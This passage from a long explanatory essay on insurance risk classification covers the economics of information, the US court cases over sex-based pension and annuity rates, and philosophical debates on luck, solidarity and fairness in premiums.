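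Less accurate forecasts do less damage. The table shows the results when a forecast correctly identifies the victim with the given probability and the neighbours then insure each other at prices that match their new risks.

| Forecast accuracy | Average squared error | Wealth after insurance | Expected utility beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 or 50 | 7.07 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 75 or 25 | 6.83 |
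| 90% | 0.09 | 90 or 10 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 or 0 | 5.00 |

Average wealth is 50 in every row, but as the forecasts improve, each neighbour faces a larger gamble on what will be forecast. Both would be better off without that gamble, and each would give up as much as 25 of their guaranteed 50 to prevent a perfect forecast. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that, in markets generally, risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the future before they had traded.

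A forecast does have social value if people can act on it. If a warning let the threatened neighbour move some belongings to safety, the perfect forecast would be worth having once it saved more than about 17 of the 100. If the neighbours sign their agreement before they hear the forecast, they keep the insurance and can still move the belongings. Long-term contracts, such as the level-premium life insurance that Arrow described, have this advantage.

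Hirshleifer also found that people can profit from information that has no value to society. In his example, identical people own claims to a harvest that will be either good or bad. If one person secretly learns which it will be, they can trade on the knowledge and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, a gain that comes entirely from other people. If everyone learns it, everyone's expected utility stays at 9.54.

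Competing insurers can be in the same position. In the earlier example, nobody knows their own risk and everyone buys cover at 500. Suppose one insurer discovers a test that identifies the safer half of the population, whose average cost is 250. It offers them cover for 300, earns 50 on each policy, and leaves its rivals with customers who cost 750 on average. The rivals have to raise their prices or adopt the test. No one has gained cover they previously lacked, and everyone now faces the risk of landing in the expensive half. Crocker, Rothschild and Snow (2025) write in *The Theory of Risk Classification* that insurers' incentives to classify are straightforward, but the social value of doing so is "less clear".

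### Competition, choice and mandates

The adverse selection argument assumes that people can refuse to buy. If the law instead requires everyone in the spiral example to buy full cover at a single price, the price stays at 500 because nobody can leave. Dionne and Rothschild show that when the law fixes the policy and makes purchase compulsory, a ban on classification only redistributes money. Everyone has full cover with or without the ban, so both outcomes are efficient. Before people know their risk, the single price is better for them because it also insures them against being a high risk.

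If people value cover at 1.25 times their expected loss, a mandate at a single price of 500 makes anyone with an expected loss below 400 pay more than the cover is worth to them. Someone with an expected loss of 100 pays 500 for cover they value at 125. A single price also removes the discount for winter tyres, so moral hazard is still a reason to vary premiums with behaviour. These are reasonable objections to a mandate, but they concern who should pay, whether the state may compel people to insure, and how to encourage care. They do not show that a single price must leave people uninsured.

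The argument also assumes competition. Dionne and Rothschild note that insurers without close competitors may use traits unrelated to expected losses to find customers who are willing to pay more. A model that does this well may be highly accurate, but it predicts how much a customer can be charged rather than the customer's expected losses.

Arrow acknowledged that efficiency is itself a value. He thought that a change that benefits everyone should be made, and called this a value judgement, though a very weak one. He added that a society with an efficient arrangement may still have reason to move to another that some people like less, and that this decision requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In Dionne and Rothschild's analysis, one must also choose whether to judge before or after the information is known. Both neighbours want to suppress the flood forecast before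 it is made, but the safe neighbour is glad to have heard it afterwards.

Defenders of accurate pricing can reply that insurers should charge expected cost and the government should give cash to people with high risks, so that everyone can buy cover at prices that still reward caution. This reply relies on a theorem, set out by Arrow, that markets can allocate goods while governments redistribute purchasing power. The theorem requires a market for every relevant good, including protection against each risk. Arrow argued that medical care does not meet this condition. There is no private market, for example, for insuring a newborn against a lifetime of high premiums. Without the missing markets, Arrow argued, governments usually cannot separate redistribution from the allocation of goods.

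Accurate predictions can still be useful under a single compulsory price. If several insurers compete to sell the same policy for 500, each has a reason to attract healthy customers and avoid sick ones. A regulator can reduce that incentive by estimating each customer's expected claims and transferring money from insurers with low-risk customers to those with high-risk ones. The regulator needs these estimates to be accurate, even though they don't affect anyone's premium.

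## The American dispute over separate rates for men and women, 1970 to 1985

While economists were working out when accurate prices help customers, feminist and civil rights groups in the United States were challenging insurers for charging men and women different rates. The dispute led to two Supreme Court judgments, several failed bills in Congress and an argument about whether an individual has an expected loss.

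### The campaign and the industry's answer

On average, women live longer than men, and young women drive more safely than young men. In the 1970s insurers therefore usually charged women less for life insurance and young women less for car insurance. They charged women more for annuities, which pay an income until death. According to the law professor Leah Wortham's *Insurance Classification* (1986), some disability policies also made women wait longer for benefits and then paid them less.

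Some of these practices reflected prejudice. Barry and Charpentier cite the historian Caley Horan, who found that training manuals of the 1970s described women as unreliable, unstable in their work and dependent on men. But activists also objected to generalisations that the statistics supported. The National Organization for Women campaigned against sex-based rates and, according to Fröhlich and Williamson, asked insurers to match prices more closely to each individual's risk.

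Men had complaints too. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, compared two male drivers in Massachusetts with the same car and coverage. A 24-year-old in East Boston with no accidents would pay $2,512, while an elderly man in Deerfield would pay $160, even with two accidents in the previous year. The gap came from age and place rather than sex, but it shows how far a group average could outweigh a driver's own record.

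The industry answered with advertisements that promoted actuarial fairness. Ochigame, drawing on Horan's research, writes that insurers presented classification as objective calculation and fairness as a technical matter beyond the grasp of activists. Actuaries were less united than the advertisements suggested. In *Risk Classification Standards*, Walters (1981) proposed seven standards for a permissible class and grouped them as homogeneous, well defined and practical. He called homogeneity the most controversial. It requires, roughly, that members of a class have similar expected losses.

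### Manhart: higher contributions for women

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran a pension plan for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women of the same age, salary and length of service received the same monthly pension. The department made women contribute 14.84% more than men because the women would live a few years longer on average. According to the judgment, reproduced on FindLaw, one woman's contributions came to $18,171.40 with interest, while a comparable man would have contributed $12,843.53.

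Employees sued in 1973 under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from discriminating against "any individual" because of sex. The case worried some actuaries, and two of their professional bodies sent the Supreme Court a brief, which Grubbs (1978) describes in *Manhart Case Brief Submitted By Society and Academy*. The Court listed this brief separately from those that urged a particular result.

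Six of the eight justices who took part found the higher contributions unlawful. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" to disqualify an individual whom it does not fit. If a job requires height, an employer may not reject a tall woman because most women are too short. Similarly, many women at the department would die earlier than the average man, after taking home less pay throughout their careers and getting nothing back for it.

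Justice Blackmun pointed out that this comparison is weak because an employer can measure a job applicant, but nobody can tell in advance which employees will die early. The department's lawyer had made a similar point at the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, and added that either the women themselves, the employer or the men must pay for women's longer average lives.

Stevens's better argument was that every group plan contains subsidies, and that "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other". Unmarried workers, for example, subsidise the pensions of married ones. He cited American figures for 1949 to 1951 in which a married man of 20 could expect to live to 70.9 and a divorced man of the same age to 60.6, yet the department did not adjust contributions for marriage. It also charged men and women equally for death benefits, although by its own reasoning women should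 have paid less.

The subsidy from men would have been small. If women's pensions cost 14.84% more than men's, a single rate would have been about 2.5% above the men's old rate and 11% below the women's. Even the 2.5% may overstate the subsidy, because the plan also paid surviving spouses, and the men's wives were likely to outlive the women's husbands. The department equalised contributions in 1975, after a change in California law, and could not show that men had left as a result. Men could leave the plan only by leaving their jobs, so the risk of adverse selection was small.

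The Court still allowed an employer to predict a plan's total cost from the number of men and women in its workforce, but not to charge each woman more because of that prediction. It also refused to order refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the old practice was lawful and because large repayments might have endangered other people's pensions.

### Norris: lower benefits for women

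Arizona let its employees save part of their wages and convert the savings into an annuity from a company the state had selected. All of the selected companies paid women less per month than men who had saved the same amount. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, enrolled in 1975 and saved $199.50 a month. According to Education Week (1983), her lawyer told the justices that women would receive $34 a month less than comparable men, which would add up to about $8,000 by age 85.

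Arizona replied that its annuities were worth the same to both sexes, because women would collect the smaller payments for longer. Suppose that men live an average of 16 years after retirement and women 20, and ignore interest. An annuity bought with 100,000 then pays a man 6,250 a year and a woman 5,000, so each receives 100,000 on average. If a single table is used for equal numbers of men and women, everyone receives 5,556 a year, which adds up to an average of about 88,900 for men and 111,100 for women.

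If a man and a woman both die 12 years after retiring, he will have received 75,000 and she 60,000 under separate tables, while each will have received about 66,700 under a shared table. Separate tables give men and women the same total on average, whereas a shared table gives the same total to people who live equally long. Both approaches use the same mortality forecasts, so a better forecast would not help choose between them.

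In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the state. Arizona had argued that a woman's smaller monthly annuity was worth as much as a man's larger one because women live longer on average. Justice Marshall wrote that this assumed what the state had to prove. The two annuities are equal in value only if the employer may use sex to predict how long an employee will live, and that was the practice in dispute. He concluded that separate tables for men and women were unlawful "whether or not the tables reflect an accurate prediction" for women as a class. The ruling applied only to contributions made after the decision.

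Norris's lawyer had urged the Court to "treat individuals as individuals, not as group statistics". Taken literally, this would also rule out a table shared by men and women, since that table assigns a woman the average of a larger group. The judgments make more sense as a ban on particular groupings. Marshall pointed out that statisticians could also produce accurate tables by race, and that if accuracy were a defence, employers could pay lower pensions to one race than to another. In 1978 Stevens had cited life expectancies of 72.2 years for white babies born in 1973 and 65.9 years for nonwhite babies born that year.

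Anyone who defends sex-based tables but rejects race-based ones therefore needs a reason other than accuracy. Blackmun had offered one in 1978, when he called life expectancy a "nonstigmatizing factor" that distinguishes women from men. This may be a good reason, but it is a claim about what the distinction means socially.

Justice Powell's dissent dealt mainly with consequences. He cited a Labor Department estimate that equal benefits would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year nationally, and predicted that employees would bear most of that cost. Arizona had already stopped offering annuities after losing in a lower court, so equal treatment had left its employees with fewer options. Two insurers had, however, agreed to offer sex-neutral annuities to the University of Minnesota.

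### Why the federal bills failed

Both judgments applied only to employers. Justice O'Connor, who cast a deciding vote in Norris, stressed that Congress was still debating whether to ban the use of sex in all insurance. Senators Hatfield and Packwood and Representative Dingell had sponsored bills to prohibit insurers from classifying people by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but none became law. Wortham counts five sets of congressional hearings on the proposal between 1980 and 1983, most of them mainly about classification by sex.

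Ochigame credits the industry's fairness campaign with defeating the proposed bans on sex-based rates, but other conditions also helped. Since 1945 Congress had left insurance mainly to the states, most of which accepted sex-based mortality tables, and the association of state insurance commissioners sided with Arizona in Norris. A ban would have raised women's annuity income, but it would also have raised the price of life insurance for most women and of car insurance for many young women. Opponents could therefore argue that it would cost many women money.

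Wortham thought the debate was too narrow, because insurers asked only whether a risk class matched costs and civil rights lawyers asked only whether it used a forbidden trait. She wanted legislators to consider also that most families could not do without insurance, and that insurers who compete by turning away expensive customers have less reason to cut overheads or improve service.

### "No one has a true expected loss"

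The industry told customers in its advertisements that each person should pay for her own risk. That slogan was hard to reconcile with the argument lawyers made in court for separate tables, which was that nobody can measure an individual's life expectancy, so pension plans have to rely on groups. If the lawyers were right, a premium can match only the average risk of some group to which a person belongs, and someone has to choose the group.

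In *Efficiency and Fairness in Insurance Risk Classification* (1985), the legal scholar Kenneth Abraham examined how this choice affects safety incentives and the sharing of losses. He concluded that "No one has a true expected loss" (quoted in Fröhlich and Williamson). Probability theorists call this the reference class problem. If a probability is the share of a class's members to whom an event happens, a person has a separate probability for each class they belong to.

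The table uses invented figures for a woman of 65 who smokes and whose parents both lived to 90. She belongs to all four classes.

| Class | Average years left | Yearly pension from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 65 | 17 | 5,882 |
| Women | 19 | 5,263 |
| Women who smoke | 15 | 6,667 |
| Women with long-lived parents | 23 | 4,348 |

Every average can be exactly right for its class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule excludes the first two rows, but it does not determine which of the last two to use if the insurer has records of only a dozen women who both smoke and have long-lived parents.

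### Does better prediction settle the choice?

Defenders of classification reply that some classes predict better than others, so choosing the best is not arbitrary. The philosopher Frederick Schauer, whom Barry and Charpentier discuss, distinguishes generalisations with statistical support from baseless ones, such as those from star signs. An insurer can test its classes by setting prices from old records and comparing them with later claims, a test that sex would pass for pensions and star signs would fail.

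Statistical models can also combine classes. In the table, smoking shortens life by four years compared with the average for women, and having long-lived parents lengthens it by four. The woman can expect 19 years if the two effects add, or 18.2 if they multiply. Her pension would be 5,263 or 5,507, a difference of less than 5%, whereas the table alone left a range from 4,348 to 6,667. Abraham's point therefore does not show that one classification is as good as another.

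The best available estimate of a woman's risk depends on what the insurer knows about her. If the insurer also learns her blood pressure, the estimate will change although nothing about her has. Powell himself accepted that the most accurate system would use every trait that correlates with mortality, and that its cost would be prohibitive. Insurers used age and sex partly because these traits are stable and easy to check. These are sensible business reasons for using sex as a predictor, but they do not make the resulting average her own risk.

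One could instead treat a probability as a reasonable degree of belief, given the evidence. This avoids the need for a true individual risk, but it makes her price depend on what the insurer knows. Fröhlich and Williamson regard subjective probabilities as unfit for decisions that affect people's welfare. That seems too strict, since an actuary with few records has to rely partly on judgement.

Chief Justice Burger, who dissented in Manhart, gave the best argument for keeping sex as a factor in setting rates. He argued that nobody knew all the reasons women outlive men, and that sorting people by sex accounts for the unknown reasons as well as the known ones. Justice Stevens had observed that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap. If so, sex would add less to the predictions of a plan that recorded smoking, but it would still improve them unless smoking and other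 recorded traits explained the whole difference.

In lawsuits in the 1980s, opponents of sex-based car insurance argued that in their case a recorded trait, mileage, could explain why women's claims cost less. Women drove less, they said, so insurers should charge for mileage. Suppose there are 500 men and 500 women, and a crash costs 10,000. High-mileage drivers crash at a rate of 8% and low-mileage drivers at 4%, whatever their sex. High-mileage drivers make up 70% of the men and 30% of the women.

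| Driver | Price by sex | Price by mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Man, high mileage | 680 | 800 |
| Man, low mileage | 680 | 400 |
| Woman, high mileage | 520 | 800 |
| Woman, low mileage | 520 | 400 |

Mileage explains about six times as much of the variation in expected losses as sex does, and once the insurer knows mileage, knowing sex does not improve the prediction. In this example the more accurate price ignores sex, but men still pay 680 on average and women 520. Rating by mileage satisfies someone who objects to being judged by sex, but not someone who thinks men and women should pay the same on average. If men also crashed more per mile, using sex would again make prices more accurate, and opponents of rating by sex would need a different argument.

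### From group averages to individual behaviour

Sociologists and historians of insurance find it ironic that insurers could answer activists' objection to being priced as average women by dividing people more finely. Fröhlich and Williamson, who draw on this research, describe a gradual move from traits such as sex towards data on behaviour that people can change. Until about the 1970s, actuarial fairness had meant charging people the average rate for a broad class. It increasingly came to mean setting a price for each individual, which left less sharing of losses between people with high and low risks.

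The activists were one cause of finer classification, but insurers already had a competitive reason to look for low-risk customers. In 1984 two actuarial writers, De Wit and Van Eeghen, argued that more data and computing power would let insurers divide customers more finely. Life insurers also began to charge smokers more during the 1980s, although the effect of smoking on lifespan had been known since the 1960s. In employers' pensions the challenge to sex-based rates had the opposite result, because the Manhart and Norris rulings replaced separate classes for men and women with one.

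Finer classification may also make prices harder to contest. Women could organise against sex-based rates because they knew which class they were in and who else was in it. A complex model still bases a customer's price on the records of similar people, but the customer cannot see who those people are. Fröhlich and Williamson warn that this reduces the opportunity for collective action.

### Sex and car insurance since 1985

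Congress never passed a general ban, so states and their courts have set the rules for private insurance. Avraham (2018), in *Discrimination and insurance*, found no consistent principle in those rules. Some courts accepted car insurance rates based on sex and age unless the rates were actuarially unsound, while others prohibited them. A survey of state laws from 2014 found that Montana banned sex discrimination in insurance, whereas California required it. American law forbids sex-based pensions from employers but often allows sex-based life insurance, while European Union law, since a court ruling in 2011, does the reverse.

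Many American car insurers still charge young men more than young women. *Auto-Insurance Rates*, published in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review in 2026, argued that federal courts should review this practice under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause. The clause binds governments rather than private companies, but state commissioners approve insurance rates, and the article treats that approval as government action. A state would then have to show that distinguishing between the sexes substantially serves an important public interest. The article contends that helping insurers price efficiently is not important enough.

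The argument has two weak points. A court might not hold the state responsible for a rate that a commissioner approved but did not choose. A state could also defend its approval on grounds other than the insurer's convenience, for example that a single rate would make young women pay for young men's crashes. The lower court in Norris rejected an equal protection claim against Arizona's pension plan, and the Supreme Court never considered that claim because Norris did not appeal its rejection.

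## Solidarity, luck and desert: the philosophical debate since 1981

Many people thought it was wrong to charge women more for a pension because nobody chooses their sex. In the 1980s philosophers developed this idea into a general theory of justice and argued about what it implied for insurance. Defenders of accurate pricing responded with their own moral arguments about ownership, consent and, most recently, equality.

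### Insurance before birth

In 1981 the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is the outcome of a risk that a person could have foreseen and declined, such as a bet on a horse. Brute luck is the outcome of a risk that nobody deliberately took, such as a meteorite hitting a house. Dworkin thought that if people start with equal resources, society should let the results of option luck stand but compensate people for bad brute luck. This distinction became the basis of luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from unchosen circumstances and acceptable when they come from choice.

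Dworkin imagined an insurance market to work out how much compensation people should get. In it, everyone has equal resources and knows how common a disability is, but not whether they will have it. Each person decides how much cover to buy. A real government would tax everyone the premium for the average policy and pay the benefit to people who have the disability. If the disability affects one person in 100, and people would on average have bought 150,000 of cover, everyone pays 1,500 and each disabled person receives 150,000.

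In the imagined market, a single price is accurate because everyone faces the same risk. After birth, when insurers can see who has the disability, the same payments become a subsidy from people with low expected losses to people with high ones. Chance solidarity has then become risk solidarity. The scheme requires an accurate base rate, but it does not justify charging people according to their individual risks.

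Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, rejects the idea that people should bear the results of option luck. He describes a motorcyclist who briefly takes off his helmet to feel the wind, crashes, and needs an operation he may not be able to afford. The rider chose to go without a helmet but not to crash, and with ordinary luck he would have got home safely. Hardly anyone likes losing, even among people who like gambling. Fleurbaey also objects to the imagined insurance market because people who mind risk less buy less cover, so some of them can end up very badly off after a loss, even if everyone started equal.

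Dworkin answered this kind of objection by arguing that if winners had to share with losers, "no one would gamble", and people who enjoy risk would lose a way of life they value. Fleurbaey would count that enjoyment when measuring how well a person's life has gone, but it does not follow that the losers should bear the whole loss.

### Smoking, genes and place of residence

Dworkin suggested that smokers who fall ill may have lost a gamble. Julian Le Grand, whose view Fleurbaey discusses, would hold smokers responsible only for the average result of smoking. Suppose smoking carries a one-in-five chance of a disease that costs 50,000 to treat. Each smoker would then owe 10,000, and the money would pay for the treatment of those who fall ill. An insurer that knew only who smoked would charge the same amount.

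The two prices diverge when prediction improves. If a genetic test showed exactly which smokers would fall ill, an accurate insurer would charge some of them 50,000 and the rest nothing. Le Grand's smokers would still pay 10,000 each, because they chose to smoke but did not choose their genes. Landes and Néron (2015), in *Public Insurance and Equality*, describe a similar pair of smokers, who smoke the same amount for the same number of years and develop the same cancer. Because of genetic differences, a few months of chemotherapy cures one, while the other needs years of expensive treatment.

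A defect in a single gene causes Huntington's disease. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 35 and 45, and nothing carriers do changes their chance of developing it. Logue and Avraham (2003) write in *Redistributing Optimally* that it is hard to think of a better example of bad brute luck. A luck egalitarian would therefore want people without the defect to help pay the costs of those who have it, however accurately insurers could predict those costs.

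Place of residence is harder to judge, because some people choose where to live and others have little choice. Even when people did not choose where they live, a ban on pricing by unchosen traits may not help those who most need help. In a 2025 law review article, the legal scholar Pantin compares poor families in modest homes beside fire-prone land with rich families who have inherited mansions in a safe area. Suppose each modest home is worth 200,000 and has a 1% chance of burning down, while each mansion is worth 1,000,000 and has a 0.4% chance. With equal numbers of each, accurate premiums are 2,000 for a modest home and 4,000 for a mansion. If insurers may use neither location nor value, everyone pays 3,000, so the poor families pay 1,000 more than before. If insurers may use value but not location, the premiums become 1,000 and 5,000. A luck egalitarian therefore has to consider who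 gains from each ban, as well as whether people chose the trait.

Accurate premiums do not separate choice from circumstance. As Landes and Néron point out, insurers charge for age and family history as readily as for habits, and they cover losses caused by bad decisions as well as bad luck. The argument that people should pay for their choices therefore supports only some of the prices insurers charge.

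### The insurers' argument about HIV

In the late 1980s American insurers had to defend screening applicants for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. The practice affected people who already faced widespread hostility. A 1988 survey by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research body that served Congress, found that 86% of commercial insurers screened for the virus. About half tested some or all applicants. One company sent its agents an "AIDS profile" and urged them to separate out applications from single men in jobs such as hairdresser, designer and antique dealer.

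Daniels (1990), in *Insurability and the HIV Epidemic*, examined the moral case that Clifford and Iuculano had made for the insurance industry in the Harvard Law Review in 1987. They wrote that an insurer has a responsibility to set premiums "consistent with the risk represented by each individual policyholder". On this view, insurers who accepted people at risk of HIV would wrong their low-risk customers, who would have to pay more. Daniels noted that this argument let insurers answer a charge of unfairness with one of their own, and spared them from defending a system that left more than 37 million Americans without health insurance.

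He reconstructed the argument in four steps:

1. All the ways in which individuals differ, including how prone they are to disease, are among their personal assets.
2. People are entitled to gain from any of their assets.
3. A society is just only if it respects such entitlements.
4. People are therefore entitled to an insurance market in which they can profit from being at low risk.

Without the first two steps, "actuarially fair" means only that a premium is accurate. Those steps turn accuracy into a right, and Daniels thought few people would accept them once they were stated. Being white or male can have market value, but employers may not legally reward it. People may profit from their talents, but they pay tax on their earnings. In each case society decides which differences may bring an advantage and how large it may be.

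Insurers also did not behave as if low-risk people had such a right. If the right existed, insurers might have to pay for research into new medical tests, or at least use every available test, so that each healthy customer could prove it. In practice they used information when it was profitable. The supposed entitlement then covers only the differences that the market happens to reward, which Daniels thought too arbitrary for a basic principle of justice. An insurer could reply that testing costs money and that no right has to be enforced at any price. Daniels accepted that costs matter, but said that someone would then have to show that a market is a fair way to decide which differences count, a debate the insurers had hoped to avoid.

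In Daniels's own theory, health care matters because illness and disability narrow what people can do with their talents. A society that owes its members fair equality of opportunity must therefore not let cost keep them from treatment. On this view, accurate premiums are not sufficient for justice, because insurers could price every risk correctly and leave the sick without care. They are not necessary either, because a compulsory, universal scheme funded by an income tax can be just even though healthy people pay far more than their expected costs.

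One correspondent objected that such schemes have to be compulsory because they treat healthy people unfairly, and nobody would join an unfair scheme voluntarily. Daniels replied that this assumes the schemes are unfair, which is the point in dispute. A healthy person's wish to leave shows that the scheme costs them money, but not that it treats them unfairly.

Daniels's conclusion depends on the special importance of health care, so it gives no reason to subsidise insurance for yachts. It also allows private insurers to charge by risk if someone else guarantees cover for the people they refuse. In that case healthy people save on premiums but pay taxes or levies towards the care of the sick. Daniels called this use of accurate premiums "bookkeeping", because it mainly determines which costs appear in premiums and which in taxes. He blamed insurers that had lobbied against reform, but he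 did not blame insurers for refusing applicants, since they were responding to incentives that the public had left in place.

### Control as a moral judgement

Some people objected that those at risk of HIV had brought the risk on themselves. Daniels distrusted this objection, because the virus usually takes so long to cause illness that many patients in 1990 could not have known, when they were infected, that their behaviour was dangerous. Few of the people who raised the objection wanted to penalise dangerous sports. Daniels suspected that much of the talk about responsibility concealed racism and hostility to gay men and drug users.

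Whether a person controls a risk is partly a factual question about whether the risk would fall if they acted differently. But in disputes over prices, people who ask about control usually also want to know whether it is reasonable to expect the person to act differently, which a forecast cannot settle. The distance someone drives at night predicts car insurance claims well, and drivers can in principle change it. Yet in survey research that Heras and colleagues cite, only 30% of Americans considered it a legitimate basis for premiums, because it would penalise people who work night shifts. Luck egalitarians make the same kind of judgement. The philosopher Shlomi Segall, whom Landes and Néron quote, treats an outcome as bad luck if "it would have been unreasonable to expect" the person to avoid it.

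Such judgements may also help to explain why life insurers waited about two decades, until the 1980s, before they generally charged smokers more. The delay may also have had practical causes, since insurers could not easily check who smoked and may have hesitated to offend a large share of their customers. But smoking predicted early death throughout those two decades, so accuracy does not explain why a surcharge seemed acceptable only at the end of them. The argument that smokers should pay more because they chose to smoke was also available in 1965.

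Better evidence can also weaken the case for holding people responsible. Daniels noted that class, education and culture strongly predict who takes up risky habits, and that genes may help to determine which smokers get cancer. A full causal account might leave very little to choice. Most people still hold each other responsible for some things, based on what they think they can fairly expect of each other, and that standard varies between societies. Daniels would have allowed modest rewards for healthier behaviour, but no penalties that put care out of reach.

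### Solidarity and equal respect

Other critics think it is a mistake even to ask who is to blame. The American political scientist Deborah Stone wrote of a "community of insureds", whose members face uncertainty together and share responsibility for each other's losses. Economists describe insurance as a source of moral hazard, but Stone also saw it as a moral opportunity, because it lets people act on their concern for others. The Finnish sociologists Lehtonen and Liukko similarly describe members of an insurance pool as responsible for one another's risks, within limits set by the insurer's technical rules.

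Landes and Néron develop this into an argument about equality. Relational egalitarians, such as the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Jonathan Wolff, want people to treat each other as equals, and they care about how resources are distributed mainly because it affects those relationships. An unemployed man who has to prove that he lost his job through lack of talent rather than lack of effort may get his money, but only after humiliating himself. A patient whose illness followed from a bad decision may get nothing. If both can claim simply as members of the scheme, nobody has to investigate them. Relational egalitarians accept that some careless people will benefit at others' expense, because they think equal respect matters more.

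Landes and Néron add that social insurance spread in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because it was difficult to establish who was responsible for an accident, an illness or the loss of a job. Making cover depend on responsibility again would bring back the problem these schemes had solved.

It is less clear what a private insurer's customers owe each other. They are strangers who joined for their own benefit and can leave when a rival offers a better price. In *Mutuality and solidarity*, Wilkie distinguishes between mutuality, in which people pay according to the best estimate of the risk they bring, and solidarity, in which they pay on some other basis. He regards mutuality as the principle of commercial insurance and solidarity as that of state insurance, which has to be comprehensive and compulsory. If he is right, arguments from solidarity support public schemes more strongly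 than a duty on each company to charge everyone the same.

### Accurate distinctions that demean

Charging people an accurate price can also insult them. *Is Actuarially Fair Insurance Pricing Actually Fair?* (Hellman, 1997) uses the insurance of battered women as a case study. In the 1990s some American insurers refused life or health cover to women whose partners had attacked them. These women may well have had higher expected costs, since an attacker may strike again. But the refusal added to the harm their partners had done, and it gave victims a reason to hide the violence from their doctors.

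In later work Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as having less worth than others. Whether a distinction demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society. A teacher who divides a class by race probably demeans some of the students, even if the reason is as innocent as it would be for dividing them by surname, which demeans nobody. This would explain why many people object to race-based premiums but not to higher flood insurance premiums beside a river, although many people chose neither their race nor their home.

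Daniels likewise called the search for gay applicants unacceptable, even if it predicted claims accurately. Three of the industry's national associations agreed that insurers should not use sexual orientation, although their advice was not binding. One of them, the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, also chose to avoid HIV tests. The association of state insurance commissioners also rejected the use of sexual orientation but could not agree about the tests. Daniels observed that the public argument over testing focused more on social harms, such as discrimination against people whose results became known, than on how well the tests predicted claims.

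People disagree, however, about what counts as demeaning. Justice Blackmun thought that separate pension rates carried no stigma for women, and the women who sued evidently disagreed. A defender of accurate pricing might add that an estimate of someone's costs does not measure their worth. *The Ideological Effects of Actuarial Practices* answers a version of this defence, that actuaries only gather knowledge and are not to blame for what others do with it. The article argues that one cannot treat a classification as mere knowledge when it significantly changes the lives of the people classified. Insurers use predictions to refuse cover or set premiums, so their predictions may insult people in a way that an unused prediction would not.

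### Consent and the limited right to underwrite

Heras and colleagues defend insurers without claiming that accurate prices are fair. They argue that any price is fair if the parties agree to it within the law, share the relevant information and are equally uncertain about what will happen. They take the idea from the seventeenth-century French jurist Jean Domat. In his example, childless friends each pay into a fund every year to provide dowries for any daughters they may have. Some will have only sons and get nothing back, but the agreement is fair because none of them knew when they joined whether they would have daughters.

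On this view, nobody needs to know the true expected loss, and a customer may reasonably accept a price above or below it. Critics such as Landes have objected that customers cannot judge such contracts, because actuaries understand the risks much better. Heras and colleagues reply that regulators can correct this imbalance by supervising insurers' estimates and deciding which traits insurers may use. But they concede that there is no systematic way to decide which traits are legitimate, so their theory does not answer the question that the campaigners of the 1970s were asking.

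Heras and colleagues test the argument on the case of Ed Stein, a healthy American who chose a subsidised private health plan at 65. Seven years later he developed a serious cancer, found no good local specialist in his plan, and could not get affordable supplementary cover outside it. Heras and colleagues think it was fair to refuse him that cover if he had understood this risk when he chose the plan. Stein said of health plans that "it is almost impossible to figure it out". Consent also doesn't help someone who, before they first apply, already has a gene that makes them costly to insure. They may be unable to afford the price even if both sides know all about the gene. Heras and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Sugden, who would use tax-funded social insurance to help people who keep losing in markets.

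In *Reasonable Restrictions on Underwriting*, Heath (2007) takes a position between the two sides. He rejects three common arguments that accurate premiums are unjust, but he also objects that the usual defences of them would give insurers more freedom than most other businesses have. Many shops, for instance, charge a single delivery fee although some customers cost more to reach, and customers who live nearby have no right to a discount. Heath concludes that insurers have a limited right to charge by risk, and that the law should accept this as the normal practice but allow particular exceptions when other important social goods are at stake.

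Elsewhere Heath argues that governments provide health insurance, pensions and unemployment benefits mainly because they can do it more efficiently than markets, which suffer from adverse selection and moral hazard. Horne and Heath, in *A Market Failures Approach to Justice in Health*, extend this approach to a complete theory of justice in health. If the theory succeeds, one can support public health insurance without believing that the healthy owe the sick a subsidy. But somebody still has to make a moral judgement about which social goods are important enough to justify an exception, and a person who ranks equal respect above low premiums will allow many more exceptions than Heath does.

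### An egalitarian case for accurate prices

Pantin's 2025 article defends accurate pricing on the same ground that critics usually use to oppose it. Charles has a genetic disease and expects medical costs of 5,000 this year, while David expects 3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected costs for full insurance, or 6,250 for Charles and 4,375 for David. An insurer with no other expenses can break even by charging them both 4,250 or by charging each his own expected cost. The table adds a third option, in which both men gain the same amount.

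| | Common price | Risk-based prices | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles pays | 4,250 | 5,000 | 5,187.50 |
| David pays | 4,250 | 3,500 | 3,312.50 |
| Charles gains | 2,000 | 1,250 | 1,062.50 |
| David gains | 125 | 875 | 1,062.50 |

Insurance creates a total gain of 2,125 at any of these prices. Neither man could have created it alone, so Pantin argues that neither has a better claim to it and that they should share it as equally as possible. The common price gives Charles 16 times David's share of the gain, while risk-based prices give him less than one and a half times David's share. Pantin supports equal shares with experiments in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. American players tend to split the money evenly, and people often reject offers they consider unfair.

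This argument does not depend on the premise that Daniels attacked. Even though David is not entitled to profit from his good health, he is entitled to a reasonable share of what the two men produce together. The argument also explains why some people who favour high taxes on the rich still feel that accurate premiums are fair.

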